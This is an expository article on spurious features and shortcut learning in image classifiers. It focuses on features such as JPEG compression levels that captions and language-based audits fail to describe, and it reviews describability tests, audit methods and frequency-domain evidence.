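# Spurious features that resist description in natural language

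## What makes a feature spurious, and what makes it describable

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Engineers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, and it comes to depend on whatever in those pictures predicts the label, which is sometimes the wrong thing. A well-known example is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Its makers gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The watermark, a small line of text near the bottom edge, appeared in about a fifth of them.

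*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this dataset. One was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC. The other was an older kind of model, built on Fisher vectors, which cuts an image into regions and computes a statistical summary of each. Both recognised horses accurately in test pictures. The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. The neural network's score fell mainly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's fell mainly on the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow,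 it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag left the neural network's output almost unchanged.

Apparently nobody had noticed the tag before, although it was plainly visible in a public benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people checking the pictures just looked at the horses. The neural network, meanwhile, had come to treat plain blue borders as evidence of an aeroplane. It accepts only square inputs, so software fills out the borders of each photograph, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after running a clustering algorithm on them.

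### Features, shortcuts and audits

Broadly, a feature is any function of the image that returns a number, such as the average blueness of the border, or 1 if a tag is present and 0 if it isn't. A classifier relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the classifier's output. Cutting and pasting the tag tested this. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, so it may not predict the label in other data. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. The source tag was a spurious feature of the dataset regardless of which model was trained on it, but it was a shortcut only for the Fisher-vector model. Researchers also call relying on a shortcut Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was actually watching the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,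 and Confounders* (2024) treats "shortcut" and "Clever Hans" as equivalent terms.

In the stricter statistical sense, a correlation is spurious when it comes from coincidence or a third factor, with no causal link between the two variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, starts from that meaning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers tend instead to judge a correlation by what it does in practice, such as whether it hurts performance or conflicts with a broader norm.

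That looseness is hard to avoid, because the people who use a label decide what it means. The Fisher-vector model relied so heavily on water to recognise boats that a hull blocking the view of the water counted against the label "boat". This might never matter for a harbour camera, but it would matter a good deal for photos of boats on trailers. Measuring the pixels alone cannot settle whether water is part of what "boat" means.

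People used to search for shortcuts by looking at heatmaps. More of the search now uses language-based audits, which express their findings in captions or hypotheses written by a language model. For example, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) might hypothesize that a teddy-bear detector responds more strongly in educational settings. It generates pictures of teddy bears with and without such settings, compares the detector's scores, and revises the hypothesis if they don't fit, for up to ten rounds. This is a real experiment, but it can only test a reliance that the agent has put into words.

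### Four properties that come apart

Spurious features that people can't see and brittle features are different groups, and neither is the same as the features that resist description. The literature blurs these groups a little. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and records one usage in which a shortcut is any feature that is brittle under adversarial attack. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output. A feature is robust, roughly, if no such change can reverse what it indicates about the label. A feature is describable if some wording lets a reader who has only the words recognise or measure it. Four cases show that these properties can occur separately.

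| Case | Spurious? | Visible to people? | Robust to small perturbations? | Describable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach behind a seabird | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: "a beach in the background" |
| Source tag on a horse picture | Yes | Yes, but easy to overlook | Yes, if each pixel may change only slightly | Yes: "a line of copyright text at the bottom" |
| JPEG quality | Yes, wherever it happens to track the label | Only at low settings | No, at high settings | Yes, for a reader with software: "saved at quality 75" |
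| Pattern added by an adversarial perturbation | Disputed | Usually not | No | Not in any obvious way |

The beach is the standard example, and researchers build datasets around it. Waterbirds, one of the datasets used in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), consists of birds pasted onto new scenes so that the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. The "yes" under robustness refers to the scene itself, because a small change to the pixels cannot turn a beach into a forest. Such a change might still fool the way a particular network detects beaches, so a model that relies on the beach could still be brittle.

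The tag shows that "small" also needs a definition. Changing every pixel slightly leaves the text legible, but large changes to a few pixels can remove the tag, since it fills only a corner of the image.

JPEG quality is the most useful row and an awkward one to classify, because it is a small perturbation that people mostly cannot see, yet it has an ordinary name and a program can measure it. JPEG is a common image format that shrinks files by discarding fine detail, and the quality setting controls how much it discards. *RECAP* (2026) describes the damage as pronounced at quality 10, subtle at 30 and nearly imperceptible at 70. Models can still respond to differences at high quality settings. When *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared settings of 70, 80 and 90 with the default, the ranking of models changed considerably on one visual benchmark but hardly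 at all on another. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models register compression. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents an image, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them which of six compression levels an image had. For some vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

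Whether an adversarial pattern counts as spurious depends on whether such patterns also predict labels in ordinary photographs. Some do, and researchers tried to isolate these non-robust features in a later experiment. A full list of pixel values would technically describe a pattern, so describability needs a length limit. People who test it do set one, usually a phrase or a sentence.

### Captionable and describable

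A feature is captionable if a captioning model mentions it unprompted when describing the image. The beach is usually captionable, but JPEG quality is not. An engineer can say "saved at JPEG quality 75", but nobody writes captions like that, so a model trained on people's captions is unlikely to produce one. Even asking the model directly may not help. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that multimodal language models often fail to detect blur, noise or compression reliably, including models built specifically to judge image quality.

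If a feature is describable but not captionable, captions miss it through a lack of attention or vocabulary. Someone who suspects the feature can still add it to the list of hypotheses, or measure it with ordinary software instead of using captions. Neither a better captioner nor a longer list will help with a feature that has no usable description at all, because both depend on having a description.

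### Testing whether words are enough

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, devised a test of describability that a phrase can fail. Without such a test, describability could seem like a matter of opinion, since almost anyone shown a set of pictures will come up with some phrase for them. They started with groups of images that neural networks had formed without labels. 3,000 groups came from SeLa, which assigns images to groups as it learns, and they made 3,000 more by clustering the embeddings of another method, MoCo. Many of the groups matched no existing category.

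A participant first sees ten images from a group, then two new ones, of which one belongs to the group and one doesn't, and picks the one that belongs. Laina and colleagues call the share of correct answers the group's coherence, or learnability. In the second version the ten examples disappear and a short written description takes their place. The score is then

$$S(G, D) = \Pr\big[\,h(D, a, b) = a\,\big],$$

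where $G$ is the group, $D$ its description, $a$ the new image that belongs and $b$ the one that does not. A coin flip decides which of the two comes first, and $h$ is the image that the participant picks. It is just the probability that a person who has only the words picks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. Some descriptions came from people. Others came from a program that captioned every image in the group and kept the caption most like the group's other captions and least like everyone else's. Participants could answer only one words-only question per group per day, so that they would not learn the group from the questions themselves.

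For ImageNet's own categories, with the category name as the description, people were right 95.6% of the time from words and 99.0% from examples. Most machine-made groups came close to that, scoring between 94% and 99% with human descriptions. The exceptions were the most mixed groups, whose images shared no single ImageNet label to any great extent:

| Accuracy on the most mixed groups | SeLa | MoCo |
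|---|---|---|
| Ten example images | 71.8% | 89.8% |
| Description by a person | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| Automatic description | 78.7% | 83.7% |

On the MoCo groups, people lost 11.5 points when human descriptions replaced the examples. They could see something that the describer had not managed to say. On the SeLa groups the words did better than the pictures, by more than 12 points. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be more explicit than a handful of examples. Image quality is just the sort of property that captions tend to leave out, and here it needed only somebody to name it. (Each figure averages over ten groups, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.)

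They also give two examples of the difference between captionable and describable. The shared feature seemed to be felt material in one group and a black circle in the other. People could easily recognise both, but the automatic descriptions were "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". They attribute this to caption datasets, which are mostly about objects and rarely about textures or patterns. Their captioning model is old by now, and a current one might well mention the felt, but the bias in what people bother to write down probably changes more slowly.

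These high scores may not carry over to shortcuts, because the wrong image in each pair was usually drawn at random from the whole dataset. If the group were horse pictures with source tags, a participant given only the word "horse" would get nearly every random pair right without knowing about the tag. A description of this shortcut has to distinguish horse pictures with tags from those without. When Laina and colleagues drew the wrong image from the most similar group, accuracy for participants shown the ten examples fell to between 55% and 75%, but the words-only scores come from the easier random pairs.

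*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used harder pairs, with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the judge instead of people. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a longer list with only a few entries active at once. The two images in each pair looked alike to the model overall but differed sharply in the feature being tested. On 200 features from bird photographs, the judge picked the image with the higher value 67.1% of the time from a one-sentence description, and 72.9% when it saw the images the description was based on. Measured from the 50% expected by guessing, the description lost about a quarter of the usable information. With weaker evidence (only the images that activated the feature most), the loss was half a point, so a single sentence seems to lose much only when there is a fair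 amount to describe. A paragraph might lose less. Gu and colleagues also dropped features that were active too often on backgrounds, which is reasonable for their purpose but removes many of the features most likely to be shortcuts.

The most demanding version of this test with human judges is in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Raters read a description of a neuron, a single unit inside a network, and marked which of 15 images contained the thing described. The researchers then estimated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activity over the whole ImageNet validation set, where 1 would mean that the description predicts the activity perfectly. Averaged over 200 neurons, the correlations for five ways of generating descriptions ranged from about 0.12 to 0.19. The best method chose from a fixed list of concepts,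 while two that used language models to write freely came out near the bottom. These scores are far below Laina's percentages, partly because raters make mistakes (on about 13% of images in a pilot), yes-or-no marks cannot capture degrees of activity, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Low scores like these are evidence only against the descriptions that were tried, and better ones may exist.

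In all such tests, a pass shows that a feature is describable, while a failure shows only that nobody has described it yet. Even a pass needs careful interpretation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated an older two-choice experiment in which participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose between two new ones. When they replaced the strong examples with uninformative ones, people still got 60% right for one model, apparently by working out what the feature was not. Laina's participants saw no weak examples, so they could not have done this. Colin and colleagues also had people write free descriptions, and warn that a feature can fire in a predictable place "yet defy verbal description". They scored the descriptions with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so a correct remark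 about compression might score badly because CLIP cannot connect the words to the picture.

None of these experiments covers the JPEG row of the table. A person who reads "saved at quality 75" and looks at two photographs can only guess which one it describes, but with a file inspector they will be right every time. Whether such a feature counts as describable therefore depends on which tools the reader may use. The definition allows a file inspector, since the reader may "recognise or measure" the feature.

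### Two ways to ask how much is missing

We can know that captions miss some features without knowing how much those features matter. One might want to measure two things, which are easy to confuse.

One is how much information about the label lies outside captions. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its label and $C$ for a caption produced from the image alone. The quantity is

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X),$$

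where $H$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the caption or the image is known. If the captions give away everything the images do, the difference is zero. It depends on the dataset and the captioner, and no classifier comes into it. (Measures of this family are already in use nearby: *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) computes the information that labelled concepts share with clusters of embeddings.)

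The other question is how much of the information a given model uses is missing from captions. One could measure this by holding fixed everything that a caption mentions, changing the rest of the image, and recording how much the model's output changes. The result would apply only to the model tested, since two models trained on the same photographs can differ completely, as the Fisher-vector model and the neural network did in their use of the source tag.

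Neither quantity determines the other. Suppose that every caption of a horse picture contains the word "horse" and none mentions the tag. The captions then determine the label, so the information about the label outside them is zero. Yet the Fisher-vector model may still classify a tagged picture almost entirely by the tag. Conversely, a dataset may hold plenty of predictive detail outside its captions that a model ignores. Both quantities also include legitimate detail, such as the exact shape of a muzzle, which few captions mention but which is part of what makes an animal a horse.

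## How a language-based audit works and where a feature drops out

Bias-to-Text is a method for finding a classifier's shortcuts by describing its mistakes in words. Kim, Mo and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It is simple enough to explain in full, and later audits reuse several of its parts.

### Bias-to-Text, step by step

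The classifier first labels a set of pictures whose correct labels are known, and a program splits each class into correctly classified and misclassified pictures. A captioning model (ClipCap, by default) then writes a sentence about each misclassified picture, and a keyword extractor called YAKE picks out the words that these captions have in common. On ImageNet, captions of ants that the classifier mistook for bees included "pink flowers in the garden", and one of the keywords was "flower", which suggests that the classifier associates flowers with bees.

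The keyword usually describes the cases where the shortcut fails, not the shortcut itself. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise blond hair mostly from pictures of women will make many of its mistakes on blond men. The keyword is then "man", and somebody has to infer that the shortcut is "woman".

Some words turn up in the captions of mistakes only because they turn up in all captions. To weed these out, Kim and colleagues give each keyword $a$ a score:

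$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the two piles, and sim is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the word and its embeddings of the pictures. A positive score means that the word fits the mistakes better than it fits the successes. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "species" scored -0.09 and "bird" -0.17. (Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so these published scores must be scaled up, apparently by 100. The real difference for "bamboo" would then be about 0.03.)

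As a check, Kim and colleagues compared these scores with the classifier's accuracy on pictures that resemble each keyword, and found a correlation of -0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check used the same CLIP similarities to measure resemblance and the same mistakes to measure accuracy, which made a strong correlation almost inevitable.

A more convincing result came from retraining. The keywords were used to sort the Waterbirds training pictures into groups, and a classifier was then trained to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 90.7%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the groups came from the dataset's own labels. So the keywords do pick out something that matters. But the audit itself doesn't change any pictures to see whether the classifier's output changes, so a high score shows only that the mistakes have something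 in common that CLIP matches to the word.

### Audits that do not start from mistakes

Bias-to-Text captions the images a classifier gets wrong, so it needs a test set that produces errors. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) object in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that ordinary test sets rarely contain the counterexamples that would expose a shortcut. If nearly all the bees in the test images appear with flowers and hardly any of the ants do, a classifier that relies on flowers will make few errors.

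Their own method, BEE, reads the classifier's weights instead. It uses a model such as CLIP that puts images and text in the same embedding space, and adds a single layer with one list of weights per class. Before training, the weights for "fire truck" are simply the embedding of the words "fire truck". Training moves them, and the movement reflects whatever else in the pictures helped to predict the label. BEE then looks for phrases that match where the weights ended up. A phrase $c$ gets the following score for class $k$:

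$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ are the trained weights and $M(c)$ is the embedding of the phrase. The score is high if the phrase fits this class much better than the class it fits worst. For "fire truck", one of the phrases was "firemen". To test it, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the first set and in 5.3% of the second, where it answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time.

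BEE reads the weights directly, but its phrases still come from captions. A captioning model describes the training pictures, YAKE extracts phrases from the captions, and a language model and a dictionary remove any that name a class.

SpurLens, introduced in *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), is a caption-free audit of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 first lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target object, such as a fire hydrant. For each item, an object detector ranks the pictures by how confidently it finds that item. The audited model then answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether a hydrant is present in the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much the item matters. Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants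 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. Across the everyday objects in the COCO dataset, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 69.7% without the most influential item.

The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* is less constrained because it generates its hypotheses as it goes. It found, for example, that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers checked this on real photographs, and the average detection score was 0.49 for photographs that fitted the agent's explanation and 0.07 for those that didn't.

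Audits in 2026 have used much the same materials. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses open-vocabulary captions and a large language model to search vision-language models for unanticipated associations, without human inspection or labelled groups. Open-vocabulary captions are not limited to a fixed list of words, but the audit can still find an association only if it appears in a caption.

### A difference in JPEG quality

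Suppose the ant pictures in a dataset came from a museum that saves its files at JPEG quality 75, and the bee pictures from a photographer who saves at 95. A classifier trained on them comes to rely on this difference, so it tends to mistake an ant for a bee when the ant's picture was saved at 95. Would Bias-to-Text detect this?

If the test pictures came from the same museum and the same photographer, compression predicts the label there too, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the audit might have little to examine. If a few ant pictures in the test set do have quality 95, the captions must describe how these exceptions differ from the other ant pictures, which is that they have *less* compression damage. A captioner would have to mention the absence of something that most people can't see even when it is present.

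Resizing could also remove the difference, though probably not if the captioner's input size is similar to the classifier's. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and most captioning models accept pictures only a few hundred pixels wide. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 400, each block becomes smaller than one pixel, and much of its trace should average away. But classifiers usually shrink their pictures too, so any trace this classifier relies on must still be present after resizing.

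The encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers, doesn't necessarily lose it either. Ramos and colleagues showed that the embeddings of some vision-language models record how strongly a picture was compressed. ClipCap writes its captions from a CLIP embedding, so it may well receive this information and leave it out of the captions.

### From the encoder to words

Much recent research on vision-language models suggests that information is lost at this stage, although mostly about features other than compression. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models' answers with information read directly from their visual encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. The encoders held enough information to do well, but the full models often performed close to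 chance.

Fu and colleagues tested three plausible explanations. They could read the information out at every layer of the model with about the same accuracy as from the encoder, so it did not appear to fade along the way. Tuning the prompt helped only a little, so the wording of the question was probably not the main cause. The remaining explanation was the language model, and when they retrained the encoder, the language model and the connection between them separately, retraining the language model helped most.

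Other studies support this. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that the encoders of two small models contained enough information to solve simple puzzles about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, though vision-language models failed such puzzles when they had to answer in words. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the language model even refines some of the visual information it receives. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), four models with quite different encoders had to judge the slant of a surface from its texture, and their failures again seemed to arise where vision meets language.

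However, a probe, a simple test for whether information is present in a model's internal numbers, may find information that the model cannot use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can also exaggerate how much a model takes from the picture, unless the experimenters repeat the test without the picture.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model ignores what the encoder gives it because it relies on names. If it can name a part of the picture, it reasons with the name, and if it can't, it tends to produce a poor description. The paper tests this with multiple-choice matching tasks. Some use things that have names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, and others use things that mostly don't, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame or a randomly generated squiggle. In the results for Qwen3VL-8B below, the last column is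 the accuracy of comparing the model's internal numbers directly, and guessing gives 25%.

| What the model must match | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | Internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object part with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object part without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shape | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented shape | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Famous face | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
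| Unknown face | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The invented shapes are the clearest case. The models' internal numbers contained the information, but reasoning in words made the answers 19 points worse. The evidence from faces is weaker, because the gap between the best answer and the internal numbers was about the same for famous faces (7.6 points) as for unknown ones (8.4). Shahgir and colleagues also tested models on matching paintings by style, which depends on texture, colour and brushwork, and the models did better on artists they could recognise. Teaching a model made-up names for the squiggles narrowed the gap, which fits the explanation.

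JPEG compression is an odd case for this account because it has a name. A model has probably read the phrase "compression artifacts" thousands of times. But the look of a picture at quality 75 as opposed to 95 has no familiar name.

### Asking about compression directly

One way to test whether models can put compression into words is to offer them the words as multiple-choice answers. For *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) applied 27 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to 100 photographs. For each of the 13,500 resulting images, models chose among four options such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3", without seeing the original. The best of 18 models got 61.9% right. The majority vote of three people with imaging experience was right on 65.7% of the 256 questions they answered.

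The models averaged 58.7% on JPEG, compared with 25% for guessing. In every question, two of the four options name the right kind of damage, so a model that always recognised JPEG but guessed at the severity would score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.7% on JPEG and the related JPEG2000 format combined. It may still have recognised them, since all the models tended to underestimate the severity of damage, but the score suggests that it was rather poor at identifying compression, even with the word "JPEG" among the options.

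Across all kinds of damage, GPT-5.4 was right 38.4% of the time at the mildest level of severity and 72.9% at the strongest. Some other models did well at the mildest level (Qwen3.5 27B got 64.7%), perhaps partly because a model that tends to answer "mild" will often be right there. Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy in four of the five pairs that Goyal and colleagues compared. These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

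An audit, however, requires writing a description, which is a different task from choosing one from a list. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tested both tasks on satellite images with 22 kinds of damage. In one part, 29 models answered multiple-choice questions about whether an image was damaged, how, and how badly. In the other, they wrote free inspection reports, which a separate language model graded from 0 to 2 for completeness, correctness and faithfulness. Models that did well on the multiple-choice questions did not reliably write good reports. Many reports were fluent and confident but had little basis in the image.

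The design used by Zhong and colleagues also shows how hard it is to test for traces that people can't see. The correct answer to "is this image damaged?" was yes only if the damage passed a threshold of visibility, and the model's reports had to match references limited to visible damage. A model that noticed faint compression and mentioned it would lose marks. This is sensible for inspecting satellite images, but it means the study did not test whether a model can report traces that people can't see, which an audit would need here.

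Even these reports were prompted by a request about quality, which ordinary captioning doesn't include. Neither DistortBench nor SenseBench measures how often a captioner mentions compression unprompted. The rate is presumably very low for settings like 75 and 95, since people rarely mention compression in captions. Asking a vision-language model to explain its answers may not help much either. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites a finding that such models mention the visual cues behind their answers even less often than the textual ones.

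### Word lists, similarity scores and generated pictures

A feature that the captions never mention cannot become a keyword. Changing the captioner may not help, since captioners learn from similar data. Kim and colleagues tried five captioners on Waterbirds and CelebA. All five produced "man", "forest" and "beach", while only some produced "lake" or "woods". This agreement makes the reported keywords more trustworthy, but all five captioners could still miss the same feature.

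The Bias-to-Text paper also tests its method on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with many kinds of artificial damage, including JPEG compression. The main paper shows results for snow, where the keyword was "snow", and frost, where it was "window". The captioner described the frost overlay as an object in the scene ("a bird on a frozen window"), which at least gives a person something to follow up. Mild compression doesn't look like any object, so a caption is less likely to provide such a clue.

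BEE loses the JPEG difference at a different point. If the embeddings record compression and compression predicts the label, training should shift the weights for "ant" and "bee" in the direction that represents compression. The weights BEE examines would then contain the shortcut. But BEE can only compare them with phrases on a list drawn from captions. It outputs the phrases that fit best and doesn't report how much of the shift they leave unexplained.

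SpurLens excludes compression from the start because it prompts GPT-4 for objects and background elements. Changing the prompt would be easy, but the next step would still fail because the object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, and compression affects the whole picture.

Even if a suitable word reached the list, its similarity score in Bias-to-Text would have to be high enough for someone to notice it. CLIP does respond to words about quality, and one established method, CLIP-IQA, rates pictures by comparing them with such words. But CLIP may not separate quality 95 from quality 75. The word's score might easily be near zero, like the score for "species", and the audit would then discard a correct keyword.

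The self-reflective agent comes closest to finding the difference. Its instructions list "quality dependencies" among the biases to look for, so it could well propose that the classifier prefers cleaner pictures. To test this, it would ask a text-to-image model for clean and compressed pictures of ants. The model might imitate the blocky look of heavy compression, but it can't apply a setting such as "JPEG quality 75" from a prompt. The surrounding software determines the actual compression, which is probably the same for both sets. The agent might therefore see no difference in the scores and reject a hypothesis that was true.

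This limit comes more from the agent's tools than from its reasoning. The agent writes its experiments in Python, which can save a picture at any JPEG quality in a line or two. But the instructions in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* allow only the provided functions, which generate, edit, retrieve, describe and display pictures.

Different audits lose the feature at different steps. Bias-to-Text most likely loses it between the encoder and the caption, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have shown that some models' embeddings contain information about image compression, and that models struggle to put other visual details into words, but they haven't shown both for the same captioner. For SpurLens and the agent, the loss is clear from the design alone.

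An audit that misses the real shortcut may report another feature instead. If the ants with quality 95 also sat on flowers more often, Bias-to-Text would return "flower" with a high score. The agent made a similar mistake with a bench detector that responded to either wooden benches or benches on a beach. It concluded that the detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often wooden.

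### What the benchmarks plant

The bench detector was one of ten extra models with two planted shortcuts each. The main benchmark, which the agent's developers built to test it, has 130 models with one known shortcut each. There are 18 types: five colours, two materials, six settings such as a kitchen or a beach, the sex and age of a person in the picture (four types), and the state of an object, such as an open umbrella. All of these are easy to put into a phrase, and this follows from how they built the models. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the planted attribute, and lowers the detector's score if the attribute is missing. For most attributes the second model is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and a written prompt such as "a red bus" tells it what to check for. A shortcut that nobody can phrase can't be planted this way. (For sex and age it is a classifier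 of faces, whose categories also have names.)

The agent's developers included some shortcuts that are unusual in real data, such as an apron detector that prefers men. The agent did worse on these than on the stereotyped versions, though it improved over successive rounds. These cases test whether the agent can find a shortcut it doesn't expect, but not whether it can find one that is hard to describe, since "worn by a man" is as easy to say as "worn by a woman".

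Other tests also use shortcuts that are easy to name. Bias-to-Text and BEE both use Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, and CelebA, where it is the person's sex. Hosseini and colleagues compare SpurLens with HardImageNet, a dataset that ranks pictures by shortcuts that people identified by eye. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 models, more than any other study of its kind, and gives backgrounds, co-occurring objects and demographic attributes as examples of shortcuts. Even shortcuts that researchers call non-semantic can be easy to name. In ColoredMNIST, for instance, each handwritten digit has its own background colour. The colour has nothing to do with the digit, but "green background" describes it accurately.

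A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that an audit finds the kinds of shortcuts that were planted, but it is no evidence that the audit finds compression or anything else that captions leave out. One could easily plant a compression shortcut by saving the images of one class at quality 75 and those of another at 95, training a classifier on them, and swapping the settings to confirm that the classifier relies on compression. The audit's answer could then be compared with an exact description of the known shortcut.

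## Frequency patterns and textures

Film grain, fine weaves and uneven lighting are spread over a whole picture, as the effects of compression are. Researchers usually study such patterns in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness rises and falls across a picture.

### Pictures as sums of stripes

If a grey picture 224 pixels wide has vertical bars that fade smoothly from dark to light and back eight times, its spatial frequency is eight cycles per picture width. Narrower bars have a higher frequency, and a gradual change from a dark side to a bright side has a very low one.

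Every picture, even a photograph of a horse, is a sum of smooth striped patterns like this one, provided that the stripes may run in any direction. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the sum needs. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, use its standard form. For a greyscale picture of width $W$ and height $H$, where $b(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, it is:

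$$F(k,l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{WH}} \sum_{x=0}^{W-1} \sum_{y=0}^{H-1} b(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i \,(kx/W \,+\, ly/H)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of cycles across the picture and $l$ is the number down it, so upright bars have $l = 0$ and diagonal bars have nonzero $k$ and $l$. Each $F(k,l)$ is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the pattern and whose angle gives the position of its bars.

The smooth bars consist of only one pattern, apart from its mirror image and the average brightness. Bars with hard edges would also require weaker patterns at 24, 40, 56 cycles and so on to sharpen the edges. So high frequencies carry outlines and fine texture, while low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade.

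The transform also works backwards, so we can filter a picture by computing its frequencies, setting some of them to zero, and turning the rest back into an image. Removing the high frequencies blurs the picture, while removing the low ones leaves faint outlines and grain on a flat background. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the inverse square of the frequency, so most of it is in the low frequencies and a good deal of fine detail can be removed before anyone notices.

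Changing a single frequency in an image alters nearly every pixel. Heatmaps show where in the image a classifier's evidence lies, so they are poorly suited to finding shortcuts based on frequency.

### Early evidence

Jo and Bengio wanted pictures that people would still recognise but whose frequencies had changed. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One version lacked the high frequencies. The other lacked about a tenth of all frequencies, chosen at random but the same for every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them, with these error rates:

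| Trained on | Tested on full pictures | Tested without high frequencies | Tested without a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Pictures without high frequencies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Pictures without a random tenth | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |

The network trained without fine detail had an error rate on full pictures only about one percentage point higher than the network trained with it. Fine detail was therefore hardly necessary for the task. Yet the network trained with fine detail came to depend on it, and made more than four times as many errors when it was removed. A 92-layer network behaved similarly. Some of the extra errors may come from the faint ripples that filtering leaves behind, which unfiltered training pictures don't contain.

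Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. The low-frequency part looks almost like the original to a person, while people can barely see the high-frequency part. They show eight cases in which a network misclassified the low-frequency part but correctly classified the high-frequency part. These cases are illustrations and don't indicate how common this is. A network they trained only on high-frequency parts scored 10% on ordinary test pictures, the same as guessing, while one trained on low-frequency parts scored 75%.

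High frequencies can be informative despite that low score, because the test pictures still contained everything that had been filtered out of the training pictures. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) avoids this mismatch by filtering the training and test pictures in the same way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, models reached more than 50% accuracy using only high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people. Fine detail therefore predicts labels well, but it isn't necessarily spurious, because it includes fur and feathers, which are part of an animal's appearance.

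### Searching for frequency shortcuts

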